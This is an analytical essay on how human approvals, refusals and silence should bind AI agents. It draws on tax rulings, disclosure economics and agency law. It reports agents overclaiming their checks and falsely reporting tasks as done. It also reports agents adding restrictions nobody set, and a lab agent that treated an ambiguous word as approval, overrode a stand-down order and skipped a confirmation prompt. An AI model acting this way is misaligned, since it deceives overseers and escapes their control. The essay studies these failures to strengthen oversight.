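An overseer might not need disclosure rules if it could get the facts by assuming the worst about anything left unsaid. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows when this works. A seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller can choose how much to reveal but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says that the box holds "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty.

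More generally, a truthful seller names a set of possible qualities that includes the real one, and the buyer pays for the worst quality in the set. That quality can't be better than the real one, so the seller can never get more than the product is worth, and gets its full value by disclosing the exact quality.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. A buyer who can detect that something is missing assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

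A records manager could read requests in the same way, assuming that there is no backup if the agent doesn't mention one. An agent seeking approval would then have to mention every fact in its favour. But this works only if the manager knows that the agent has the facts and can check what it says.

Managers often can't be sure what an agent knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose information about a product is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has bad results or has learned nothing.

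Suppose a share *r* of folders contain a contract that the customer has renewed, and an agent checks a share *k* of folders for renewals. The agent says so when it finds none but stays silent when it finds one. If a request doesn't mention renewals, the chance that the folder contains one is

*r* / (1 − *k*(1 − *r*)).

If one folder in five contains a renewal, and the agent checks half the folders but reports the result only when it finds no renewal, then a folder it says nothing about has a one in three chance of containing one. A trusting manager would assume the chance was still one in five. If the agent checks 90 percent of folders, the chance rises to 71 percent, and if it checks all of them, silence means the folder certainly contains a renewal.

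The company can solve much of this problem by requiring the agent to look for renewals, test for a backup and read the policy before it asks. If the request then omits any of these checks, the manager has reason to be suspicious. Unlike the apple buyer, the manager can also often find out what the agent has seen, because software can record which files it opened. This works only if the company keeps such a log and a person or program compares it with the request.

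Some of the agent's statements are easier for the manager to check than others. Software can confirm that a backup exists, but nobody can easily confirm that a contract "has no further value". Grossman considered this problem too. A carmaker may be unable to prove that its cars are well built, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe. If it offers less than a full warranty, buyers become suspicious. An agent can't compensate the company for a mistake, but it can keep a copy of the contracts for 90 days, which offers similar protection. If keeping a copy would be cheap and the agent still asks for permanent deletion, the manager has a reason to ask why.

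A manager who assumes the worst about every omission will refuse some agents that only left something out by mistake. Those refusals are acceptable when there is no backup, because false approvals then do far more damage than wrong refusals. When there is a backup, this much suspicion would mostly waste time.

### What reviewers approve when they see less

Real reviewers seem much less sceptical than the buyers in these models. This matters because human approval is one of the main safeguards on agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use asked people to approve actions during a task.

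In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and in half of them the action would have broken the user's instructions. Volunteers could detect two-thirds of these violations only by connecting the action with earlier steps, as with splitting. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive "summary totals only", but the agent has already copied raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, a request that looks harmless by itself.

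The volunteers were divided into four groups of 20, which saw different amounts of information:

| What reviewers saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
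| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

These reviewers approved more than half of the forbidden actions without seeing the history, whereas a buyer in Grossman's model would have treated its absence as bad news.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the same facts around their combined effect may have reduced false approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain because the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The new arrangement didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and each group approved 7 of 30 in those cases.

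The experiment varied how much reviewers saw, not how favourably the agent described it, so it provides good evidence about omission and splitting but little evidence about leading wording. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media to judge invented tasks, and a records manager with a job to lose might be more careful than they were.

### Agents that overstate their own checks

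A full request can still mislead if the agent claims to have done checks it didn't do. The manager may approve the deletion because the agent reports that it read all 412 contracts and found no renewals, when it hadn't read them all.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models review tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's limits, and a file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. The agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap.

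Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Assigning parts of the review to helper agents increased coverage, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

Similar problems occur in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real developers. In a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, 69 percent overstated success. One agent said its repair ensured that a database's tables existed, but its code had discarded every command that would have created them.

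These are mostly reports on finished work, and agents may write more carefully when they ask for permission. But a request to delete the folder contains the same sort of claim, about which files the agent read and what it found.

Software can catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's work log. Its average F1 score was 0.93, about 0.13 higher than the same model's score when given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. A company could run a similar check on every request before the manager sees it, but a detector tested on coding reports might do worse on questions about company policy.

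### Deliberate slant and slant from training

None of these findings shows that agents slant questions on purpose, though an agent with a goal of its own might. Smyth and colleagues did not pressure the agents to lie, and they identified false claims by comparing them with the log, without judging the agents' intentions.

Training could produce the same wording without the agent planning it. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that believes an agent's account of its success rewards the account instead of the work. They cite a model trained to simulate the results of an agent's actions, which learned to add assurances of success to its output and got higher scores from an AI judge without becoming more accurate. An agent rewarded in training for getting approvals could likewise learn to write "dead paperwork" because requests with that phrase were approved more often.

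Some errors even work against the agent, so they are unlikely to be attempts to get its way. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied the summaries that agents write so they can continue a long task. Some of these summaries contained restrictions that nobody had imposed, often after the agent had reasoned that an ordinary action needed approval. Replacing the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" with a more specific one reduced the share of such summaries from 5.0 to 1.8 percent in one set of tests and from 1.8 to 0.3 percent in another.

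Summaries can also contain false permissions. When the researchers planted a false approval, adding the true list of permissions only partly corrected its effect. This is another reason to keep the record of approvals in software the agent can't rewrite.

Outsiders can also slant a question. In the invoice example, the agent copied the raw rows because it followed instructions that an outsider had hidden in a vendor's note. Its request to send the report was misleading, but the agent may not have detected anything wrong.

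A company could test for deliberate slant by comparing how an agent describes the same folder when a yes would help its task and when it would make no difference. It could also vary whether the agent expects the manager to open the files. If the description becomes more favorable only when the agent has something to gain and doesn't expect the manager to check, a deliberate strategy is more likely. This wouldn't be proof, because training can also teach a habit that appears only in certain situations.

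Threats and penalties can discourage deliberate slant, but they do little about honest mistakes. Even the IRS declaration covers only what the signer knows and believes. Unintended slant requires better training, in which the evaluator checks requests against the log and doesn't reward the agent for an approval that depended on a false or incomplete description. Taking the key facts directly from the log helps in both cases, because the manager then relies less on the agent's account.

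A company can also measure slant without knowing its cause. It could give a second manager the full file for a random sample of requests and count how often the answer changes from yes to no. Some changes would reflect ordinary disagreement, so the company should compare the result with how often two managers disagree when both have the full file.

### A model request

The IRS offers taxpayers a sample request that starts with the facts and the ruling they want, then covers the law, the analysis and any related requests. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original words, the exact action, its combined effect and the evidence for each claim. A request about the contracts folder could combine these ideas:

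| Part | What the manager reads | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | This would permanently remove the company's only copies of 409 customer contracts. | Software |
| Instruction | "Clear out old files to cut costs." | Software |
| Action | Delete 409 of the 412 files in the expired contracts folder. The list is attached. | Software |
| Question | Does "customer records" in the retention policy include contracts that ended more than seven years ago? | Agent |
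| Facts | The customer database shows that these 409 contracts ended more than seven years ago and shows no renewals. The other three have no end date and would stay. The agent has not checked for renewals agreed by telephone or email. Deletion would save about $100. | Agent, with links to the log |
| Case against | The policy makes no exception for expired contracts, and the company might need them if a customer sued. | Agent |
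| Reversibility | There is no backup. Keeping a copy for 90 days would cost about $10. | Software and agent |
| Related requests | Nobody has asked about this folder before. The same job will also delete duplicate backups, none of which contain these contracts. | Software |
| If no answer comes | The files will stay, and the agent will list them as unfinished work. | Company rule |

The effect comes first so that the manager sees it before the agent's argument. Joshi (2026) advises a similar order in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, based mainly on experience building a harness, the program around a model that turns its replies into actions. Because the model writes the description of an action, "a dangerous command can carry a calm reason", so Joshi shows the harness's own warning first, on a separate line. The statement of the effect shouldn't call the deletion a breach, though, because the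 manager has to decide whether it is one.

Software can get the effect wrong too. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to track where files came from caught 89 percent of 120 violations in a separate test. It reports "unknown" when its evidence is incomplete, which is better than treating missing evidence as a sign of safety. The agent should likewise list what it hasn't checked, as it does here with renewals agreed by telephone.

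An agent can write all this in seconds, while the IRS estimates that taxpayers spend an average of 80 hours on paperwork for its ruling procedures. But the manager still has to read it, and a tired one may not, so the details should go in the attachments.

The last line of the request keeps silence from being treated as approval. Joshi describes harnesses that refuse automatically after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. Leaving this folder in place is safe, but if a law required deletion by a certain date, the request should give that date and name a second person to ask.

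If the manager says no, the reply should state who refused, why, and that the deletion did not take place. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. Knowing the reason lets the agent tell whether a new fact would justify asking again. Joshi says it is an open question whether models will try a refused action again in different words, so the next manager should see the refusal even if the agent doesn't mention it.

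## What it means for an answer to bind

Suppose the records manager reads the request about the contracts folder and says yes. The agent deletes 409 contracts, and a month later the company's lawyers decide that the retention policy protected those contracts. Whether that answer still helps anyone depends on whom it binds, to what, on what conditions, and for how long.

### Whom a tax ruling binds, and for how long

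A letter ruling binds the IRS to apply the stated tax treatment to one taxpayer's transaction, but it does not bind the taxpayer. If the taxpayer is a company, its shareholders may also rely on the ruling for directly related items on their own returns, but a competitor with an identical deal may not. Much like the shareholders, helper agents that carry out part of an approved deletion can rely on the approval for their part.

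For a ruling to bind the IRS, the taxpayer must have described the facts correctly and carried out the deal substantially as proposed, and the law must not have changed. If the taxpayer misstated or left out a fact the ruling depends on, the IRS revokes the ruling retroactively, even if the mistake was honest.

The IRS can also revoke a ruling because it was wrong or no longer fits the agency's views. Unless the IRS decides otherwise, the revocation applies to every past year that is still open to reassessment. But the agency generally does not apply it retroactively if the law has not changed, the ruling concerned a proposed deal, and the taxpayer relied on it in good faith and would be harmed by a retroactive change. If the IRS rules that a series of payments is tax-free and later revokes the ruling, the taxpayer ordinarily owes no tax on payments received between the ruling and the revocation,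 but owes tax on later ones.

A taxpayer who acts before the ruling arrives gets no such protection, because there is no answer yet to rely on. Likewise, if an agent deletes the folder before the manager answers its question, the company should treat it as having acted without an answer, even if the manager later says yes.

The IRS can revoke a letter ruling and decide how far back the revocation applies, so the ruling is less secure than the word "binding" suggests. Oral advice is weaker still, since a taxpayer can't cite it when asking the IRS to limit a revocation. A closing agreement is permanent, but the IRS signs one only if either finality is useful, or the taxpayer has good reasons for wanting it and the government loses nothing by it.

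| | Oral advice | Letter ruling | Closing agreement | A manager's yes, on the same model as a letter ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | The IRS | The IRS and the taxpayer | The company, including whoever reviews the agent's work |
| To what | Nothing | The tax treatment of one transaction | The outcome on one issue or liability | Not faulting anyone for the deletion |
| On what conditions | None apply | True facts, deal done as proposed, same law | No fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact | True description, deletion done as described, same policy |
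| Until when | Not applicable | Until revoked, usually without touching the past | Permanently | Until someone says stop, without touching finished deletions |

### What an overseer could promise an agent

A manager who promises to stand by their approval of a deletion could mean that nobody will stop it, that nobody will be penalised for it afterwards, or that it won't count against the agent in training.

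A promise of no penalty mostly protects people. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that the law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, which software doesn't face. But the employee who started the clean-up faces consequences, and the manager's approval can remove them. The company could restrict the agent's access or replace the agent, but it isn't clear that a given model would behave differently to avoid this.

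A penalty can change an agent's behaviour through training. The manager can't promise anything about training if the company rents its model from a developer, because the developer decides what to train on. Whoever makes the promise must also make sure the approval reaches the person or program that grades the agent's work. Otherwise, the grader will see only that the agent deleted protected contracts and will penalise it.

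Such a promise can also make an agent too trusting. Suppose there is no backup, the agent is 80 percent sure the deletion is allowed, and the careless manager approves half of the forbidden deletions. Asking this manager and obeying the answer is worth −$135 to the company. But if training neither rewards nor punishes a forbidden deletion that the manager approved, the same choice is worth 0.8 × 100 − 15, or $65, to the agent. The agent would learn to ask the careless manager and delete the folder whenever the manager approves.

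Without the promise, training would penalize the agent for the full damage. Even after this manager says yes, there is a one-in-nine chance that the deletion is forbidden, so the agent would leave the folder alone. That is the right choice for the company here, but the manager's decision becomes one more piece of evidence for the agent to weigh. The agent would also need to know how often the manager is wrong, which the company can measure much more easily.

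The promise therefore seems worth making if, like the IRS's, it requires good faith. It shouldn't cover an agent that had reason to think the yes was a mistake, for example because the manager's reply mentioned a backup that doesn't exist. The developer should still be able to teach later versions that expired contracts are protected, just as the IRS can change its position for future payments.

### Whether a binding yes removes the power to halt

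A promise never to stop the agent is more troubling, and someone could object that every binding yes contains one. The argument runs as follows:

1. An overseer who gives a binding answer may not later act against what it approved.
2. Stopping an approved action is acting against it.
3. So an overseer who gives a binding yes gives up the power to stop the action.
4. An overseer must always keep the power to stop an agent, because the yes may have been a mistake and circumstances may change.
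5. So an overseer should never give an agent a binding yes.

A binding answer only prevents the overseer from holding the approved act against the asker. The opening premise wrongly treats it as a promise about everything the overseer might do later. The need to keep the power to stop an agent is hard to dispute, but a binding answer doesn't take that power away. In the tax-free payments example, the IRS ends the exemption from one day to the next and still honours it for the payments already made.

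The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, separates past and future in much the same way. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal, the person for whom the agent acts, can revoke the agent's authority regardless of any agreement between them. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, so the agent had authority for what it did before then.

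A power that someone holds for their own or a third party's benefit is an exception, such as a lender's power to sell property that secures a loan. The borrower can't normally revoke it, since that would defeat its purpose. An agent that clears out files for its company holds its power for the company's benefit, so the exception doesn't entitle it to continue after the company revokes that power.

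The manager can therefore tell the agent that it may delete the listed files until someone tells it to stop, and that nobody will fault it for files it deleted before then. A promise about training needs more care, because promising never to retrain the agent after an approved mistake would limit the company's power to correct it.

Stopping can still harm the user. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a rental apartment and then must send the application documents. The letting agency's own agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, so a security monitor shuts the process down. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and never gets to choose which to protect. A person handling the application could have negotiated.

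Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a recovery step to the permission, so that a halt also triggers whatever can limit the loss. They hypothesize that easy recovery would tempt developers to neglect the checks before an action. For the contracts folder, the simplest precaution is to order the work so that stopping is safe at any point. If the agent is moving contracts to cheaper storage, it should copy each one and check the copy before deleting the original. It then never needs to argue that it should finish before stopping, an argument an agent could make about almost any task.

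Overseers can't undo everything an agent does. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that revoking an agent's access can block its future reads but can't recall information it has already sent. Once the agent has submitted a request to another service, only that service can cancel it. If the request timed out, revocation prevents a retry but doesn't show whether the original went through. The power to halt an agent is most useful before the irreversible step, so early approval shouldn't be a reason to stop watching.

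Stopping an approved task can also be a hidden penalty. If training scores the stopped task as a failure, the agent loses its reward and may learn to finish before anyone can intervene. The promise not to penalize the agent for an approved act should therefore also cover any work left undone because of the stop.

The company's freedom to halt the work makes its approval less certain. This hardly matters for a deletion that takes a minute, but it could matter for a six-month project. If other people need more certainty, the company can promise them notice or compensation instead of promising the agent that it may continue. The company can also safely make its decision final once the work is over, as in a closing agreement, because there is nothing left to halt.

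### What an approval covers

The manager approved a deletion, but the agent carries it out through a series of tool calls, which are commands to programs. Approving the tool would be far too broad, since a program that deletes expired contracts can also delete current ones. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, define an agent's authority by the effects it may have in a particular task, such as which data it may disclose and to whom, or how much it may spend.

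Let *C* be the set of approved effects and *κ*(*x*) the set of effects that a tool call *x* could have. The call may go ahead only if

*κ*(*x*) ⊆ *C*,

which means that everything the call could do is on the approved list. Software repeats this test before every call, because the agent may have changed its plan and the tool may have changed too. If nobody has described a call's possible effects, it fails. In the storage clean-up, *C* would include permanently deleting any of the 409 listed contracts. A command to delete everything in the folder would fail, because it would also remove the three contracts with no end date.

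Wei and Xiong prove that no unapproved effect can occur if every effect passes through this test and the tool descriptions are complete. Completeness is the harder condition to meet, especially for another company's service. They specify the scheme but do not measure how it works in practice.

The limits of even a precise approval may not reach the system that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the agent receives a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks only that the credential is genuine, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob. Similarly, the manager may approve 409 deletions while the agent's account can delete anything in the archive, so the program that deletes the files has to receive the approved list.

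Defining approval by effects also shows when one decision covers several calls. The agent needs 409 deletions to do what the manager approved, and none of them needs a new question. Zhou and Zhang likewise suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Joshi describes a much stricter rule for commands that leave the sandbox, the closed-off area where an agent normally works: a saved approval covers only a byte-for-byte identical command. That makes sense where a small change in wording could have a large effect, but applying it to the contracts could mean 409 prompts, and the manager might stop reading them.

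Limits on quantity need a shared count. If a user approves one purchase and the agent gives two helpers permission to buy one item each, each can obey its own limit and the user still ends up with two. A retry after a timeout can cause the same problem. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent reserve part of the limit before it acts and give every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier, so that the seller can recognise a repeat.

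Facts can also change between the approval and the action. Under the American Law Institute's account, an agent's authority ends when it should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If one of the 409 customers renews, the agent can drop that contract from the list and continue. If a customer threatens to sue over an expired contract, the agent should stop and ask again, because the company may now need the files. It needn't ask again if someone creates a backup, since that only makes the deletion safer.

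Leaving this judgment entirely to the agent would be risky, since it may not see why a fact matters. The manager can reduce the risk by stating in the answer the facts it depends on, for example that no contract on the list has been renewed and no customer on it is in a dispute with the company. Software can then check both facts just before the deletion.

### What an approval implies without saying so

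No approval lists every step, so agency law recognizes *implied authority*, which covers what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants done to carry out the task. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Since the boss stressed urgency and set no spending limit, the assistant probably had the authority to use FedEx. The paper also cites a 1999 US case in which authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

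By this standard, the manager's yes lets the agent open the contracts to confirm their dates, and probably lets it pause a backup job that is using the folder. It doesn't let the agent remove a legal hold, a lock that preserves files for a court case. The lock is evidence that somebody with authority wants the files kept, so the agent can't reasonably believe the manager's yes covers removing it.

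The legal test relies partly on a remedy that doesn't work against AI agents. In a version of the courier example by Riedl and Desai, the boss sets a limit of $100 and the assistant spends $150. If that exceeds the assistant's authority, the assistant owes the extra $50. A company can't collect $50 from an AI agent, so it should allow the agent less implied authority than it would allow an employee. A sensible limit would be to allow only steps that the task needs, that the company can undo, and that no instruction or lock forbids.

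An agent must also not treat text it reads as permission to do more than the user allowed. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner company's contact. The agent may use a trusted directory to find that the contact is Alice, because this only fills in a detail the user left open. If a document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, the agent needs the user's approval, because adding Bob changes who receives the report.

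### The agent that took "continué" as approval

An incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory shows what happens when nobody has settled any of this. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs it from chat messages, command records and files. The lab used six AI agents. One ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and handled daily operations, and another ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the first agent's work.

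The lab's head had asked both agents about a new software tool. The operations agent recommended "immediate installation", but the reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown that the lab needed it. The head agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the operations agent to stand down, and the operations agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The agent correctly identified a configuration problem in the lab's systems and proposed the tool as the solution. The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began installing in the same turn.

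The first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent reran the command with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 existing ones. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine, tried to set up authentication, and attempted a command that required administrator rights, but the system blocked it. Twelve minutes after the conversation began, the head asked the agent what it was installing and told it to stop, and it did. The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide package the next day, but the lab discovered the add-ons and the damaged registry only in a later investigation.

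The reply was unclear mainly because the agent had praised the tool without asking whether it could install it. "Continué" could just as well have meant that the agent should go on with its summary, and the head habitually used the word that way. The agent's standing instructions also conflicted, telling it both to ask first about anything uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". The agent announced the approval and acted on it at once, which left the head no time to correct the misunderstanding.

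The stand-down makes the agent's reading much harder to defend. An assistant who heard a firm no at noon and an ambiguous word at six could not reasonably conclude that the boss had changed their mind. Even if "continué" had meant "install it", it would have covered at most the first installation, not changes to the whole machine or the use of administrator rights, which have much wider effects. The agent treated each obstacle as a technical fault rather than a limit on its authority.

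To get a valid yes, the agent would have had to ask whether it could install the tool, say where it would put it and what it might overwrite, and mention that the head had decided against it that day for reasons that still applied. It would then have had to wait for the head to answer that question. Agency law sets a similar standard for an agent who wants consent to an otherwise disloyal act. According to the American Law Institute, the agent must act in good faith and disclose the material facts, and the consent must concern a specific act or a specified type of act.

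Cuadros and Maiga recommend enforcing this in software. A consequential command would run only with an approval token from outside the agent, and each step to a higher level of access would need its own approval. The token requirement would probably have stopped the agent at the confirmation prompt. Requiring separate approvals would have stopped it only at the machine-wide package, after it had installed the add-ons and overwritten the registry.

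This is a single case, and one of the investigators built the system and took part in the incident. The agent had unrestricted command-line access, and the lab had no policy on installing software, which may explain most of what happened. The case can't show how often agents misread a reply like this, or whether the forwarded thread prompted the agent to act.

### What a refusal forbids

The comparison with tax is weakest for refusals. An adverse ruling is only a warning to the taxpayer, who may still go ahead with the deal and argue about the tax later. An overseer's refusal is an order that an AI agent must obey, just as a human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions.

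The order should cover the effect, not only the command that would have caused it. If the manager refuses to let the agent delete the contracts, the agent must not overwrite them with empty files or set an earlier expiry date on the folder so that another program deletes them. It may move them to cheaper storage if the manager wants them available for a possible lawsuit, but not if the manager wants them left exactly where an auditor expects to find them. If the agent doesn't know the reason for the refusal, it should ask before trying an alternative.

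*AC4A* (2026), a system that controls what agents can access, lets its user choose what happens after a denial. In one mode, the agent asks for the missing permission. In another, it suggests a workaround that avoids the forbidden resource or asks how to proceed. In a third, it retries until the system grants the permission automatically, so the denial does little more than delay the agent.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, found that a user's "no" could become a short pause, a lasting rule, an instruction the model may or may not follow, or a note the user never sees. In one assistant, a model first decides whether the reply was a refusal, so it could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or fail to recognize it as one.

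Agents can also read a refusal too narrowly. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested models that had to cancel a subscription while the company offered discounts or a pause. The models didn't treat the instruction to cancel as a refusal of these offers unless the user had ruled them out in advance. In 440 of these runs the subscription continued, and in 184 of those the agent told the user it had cancelled the subscription. More than half of these false reports came from one very small model, so stronger models may do better. A manager who refuses a deletion would still be wise to name the obvious substitutes the refusal also covers.

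A refusal should last until someone with the authority to lift it does so. The agent can report a new fact and ask again, but it can't decide that the reasons no longer apply. When the Cincinnati lab questioned its agent afterwards, the agent replied that the tool's benefits were so high that they "surely" invalidated the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga rightly don't treat this reply as reliable evidence of why the agent acted, but a refusal has to withstand such reasoning. The order was only a message in a conversation, and Cuadros and Maiga recommend turning such decisions into rules that software enforces.

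### What silence means

Taxpayers sometimes write to the IRS to confirm what an official told them by telephone. The IRS doesn't answer these letters, and under its explicit rule, the lack of a reply is not a confirmation. Otherwise, taxpayers could turn informal remarks into rulings by writing them down and waiting.

An agent could announce that it will delete a folder at five o'clock unless somebody objects. Silence wouldn't amount to approval, because it may only mean that nobody read the message. A manager can agree in advance that silence will count as a yes for small, reversible actions, but then the approval comes from that agreement. Watching an agent work without stopping it isn't approval either, since the person may not understand what it is doing. The head of the Cincinnati lab, for example, had to ask what the agent was installing.

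Silence isn't a refusal either. Joshi lists "nobody present" and a person's refusal as separate reasons a system can give for blocking an action. Both leave the folder in place for now, but they allow different next steps. After a refusal, asking another manager the same question would be a way around the decision. If the first manager never replied, the agent can send a reminder or ask someone else with the authority to answer.

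## The work that questions make for overseers

A manager who hasn't replied about the contracts folder may have too many questions waiting. Every answer takes somebody's time, and agents can write questions much faster than people can read them. Tax authorities ration their answers even though taxpayers ask far less often than agents do.

### How the IRS limits its work

The IRS charges for a letter ruling according to the taxpayer's gross income. Between 2024 and 2026 it raised the income limits for its reduced fees, which changed the price most for mid-sized businesses.

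| Gross income | Fee in 2010 | Fee in 2024 | Fee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $250,000 | $625 | $3,000 | $3,450 |
| $250,000 to $400,000 | $2,000 | $8,500 | $3,450 |
| $400,000 to $1 million | $2,000 | $8,500 | $9,775 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $14,000 | $38,000 | $9,775 |
| Over $10 million | $14,000 | $38,000 | $43,700 |

The fees are also lower for questions that take less work to answer. A taxpayer pays once for several issues in the same transaction but separately for unrelated transactions. If related companies need substantially identical rulings and apply together, each ruling after the first costs $4,370, a tenth of the standard fee. Changing an accounting method costs $13,225 if the IRS has to consider the request individually, and nothing if a published procedure allows the change automatically.

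The IRS uses its no-rule list to exclude other questions altogether. The main part of the list has 154 numbered entries in 2026, though some only point to other entries. The IRS won't say, for example, whether an estate is taking unreasonably long to settle, or whether a worker will count as an employee in a future job. It also won't rule on changes to certain trusts if the facts resemble an example in its regulations.

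The IRS may also refuse a question because it lacks the resources to answer it. It then treats everyone who asks about that issue the same way, and considers adding the issue to the list at the first opportunity. A company short of reviewers could announce that nobody will answer questions about old invoices this month, which is fairer than answering whichever agent asks first.

Those who do get a ruling may wait six months or more. Since 2022 the IRS has offered a fast track for some corporate rulings, with a target of 12 weeks. It is faster partly because companies that use it must do more of the preparation and answer follow-up questions sooner. AI agents could do that kind of work with almost no effort.

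### Whether fees shut out small taxpayers

A flat fee is hardest to justify for people with little at stake. Suppose a taxpayer sees a one-in-five chance that the IRS would reject its reading of the law, and expects an audit to find the item. Under the decision rule, a $43,700 ruling is worth buying only if the rejection would cost more than $218,500. At the lowest fee, the rejection would have to cost more than $17,250.

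Brady and Kallash-Kyler (2024) argue in *How IRS Fee Increases Are Hurting Tax Compliance and Administration* that rising fees have driven taxpayers away, and report that requests fell from 1,228 in 2014 to 48 in 2023. They write for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes.

Those figures probably don't cover all letter rulings. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) places the current version of the table they come from next to tables on tax-exempt organisations and retirement plans. The IRS also expects 3,956 people and organisations a year to do the paperwork for its main ruling procedure, although that estimate includes other kinds of letters. The number of requests doesn't follow the fees closely either. It rose by 7 percent in 2014, when two of the three fees went up, and fell by about a quarter in both 2022 and 2023, when no fee changed.

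The IRS issued 1,436 rulings in 2007, but a reliable count for later years is hard to find. The IRS's *Chief Counsel*, an overview of its lawyers' work, reports that they closed 47,575 cases in fiscal year 2025, 10 percent of them through guidance and assistance. That category presumably includes letter rulings, but it also covers published guidance, treaties, legislation and public outreach, so the number of rulings was probably well below 4,760. The overview doesn't show whether the number has risen or fallen since 2007.

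The reduced fees remove much of the objection for individuals. They do less for businesses, because the IRS adds the cost of goods sold back into a business's gross income and sometimes includes the income of related owners and companies. A wholesaler with $11 million in sales and a tiny profit would pay the full $43,700. The AICPA, a professional body for accountants, still expects small and closely held businesses to face the highest fees, according to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor.

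Brady and Kallash-Kyler also argue that the IRS learns from requests which parts of the law confuse people, so a fee that discourages requests hides that confusion. For the same reason, a company that limits its agents' questions should have them log the ones they didn't ask. If the log held forty unasked questions about "customer records", the records manager would know to rewrite the policy.

### How many reviewers fifty agents need

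Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each agent asks 12 questions an hour, and a person takes one minute to answer each question. Answering them all takes 600 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy ten reviewers working without breaks.

Ten wouldn't be enough in practice, because questions arrive unevenly and a reviewer can't save an idle minute for a busy one. The problem is easiest to see with a single reviewer, who can answer 60 questions an hour. If questions arrive at random and their lengths vary randomly around one minute, the average time from asking to getting an answer is

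1 / (60 − *λ*) hours,

where *λ* is the number of questions per hour. Four agents ask 48 questions an hour and wait five minutes on average. With a fifth agent, *λ* reaches 60 and the backlog grows without limit. A company that wanted its reviewers busy only 80 percent of the time would need 13 of them for the 50 agents.

One minute is also very little time for a question like the one about the contracts folder. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the $15 cost of that question covers 15 minutes of review. At 15 minutes a question, 50 agents would need 150 reviewers.

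Tax authorities rarely receive idle requests for binding answers, because the paperwork discourages people even before the fee does. An AI agent doesn't give up money or free time to prepare a question, so only a limit or a penalty gives it a reason to hold back.

### What people do when agents ask too often

Most companies leave the questions to whoever is using the agent instead of hiring ten reviewers, and that person starts to click through them without reading or turns them off.

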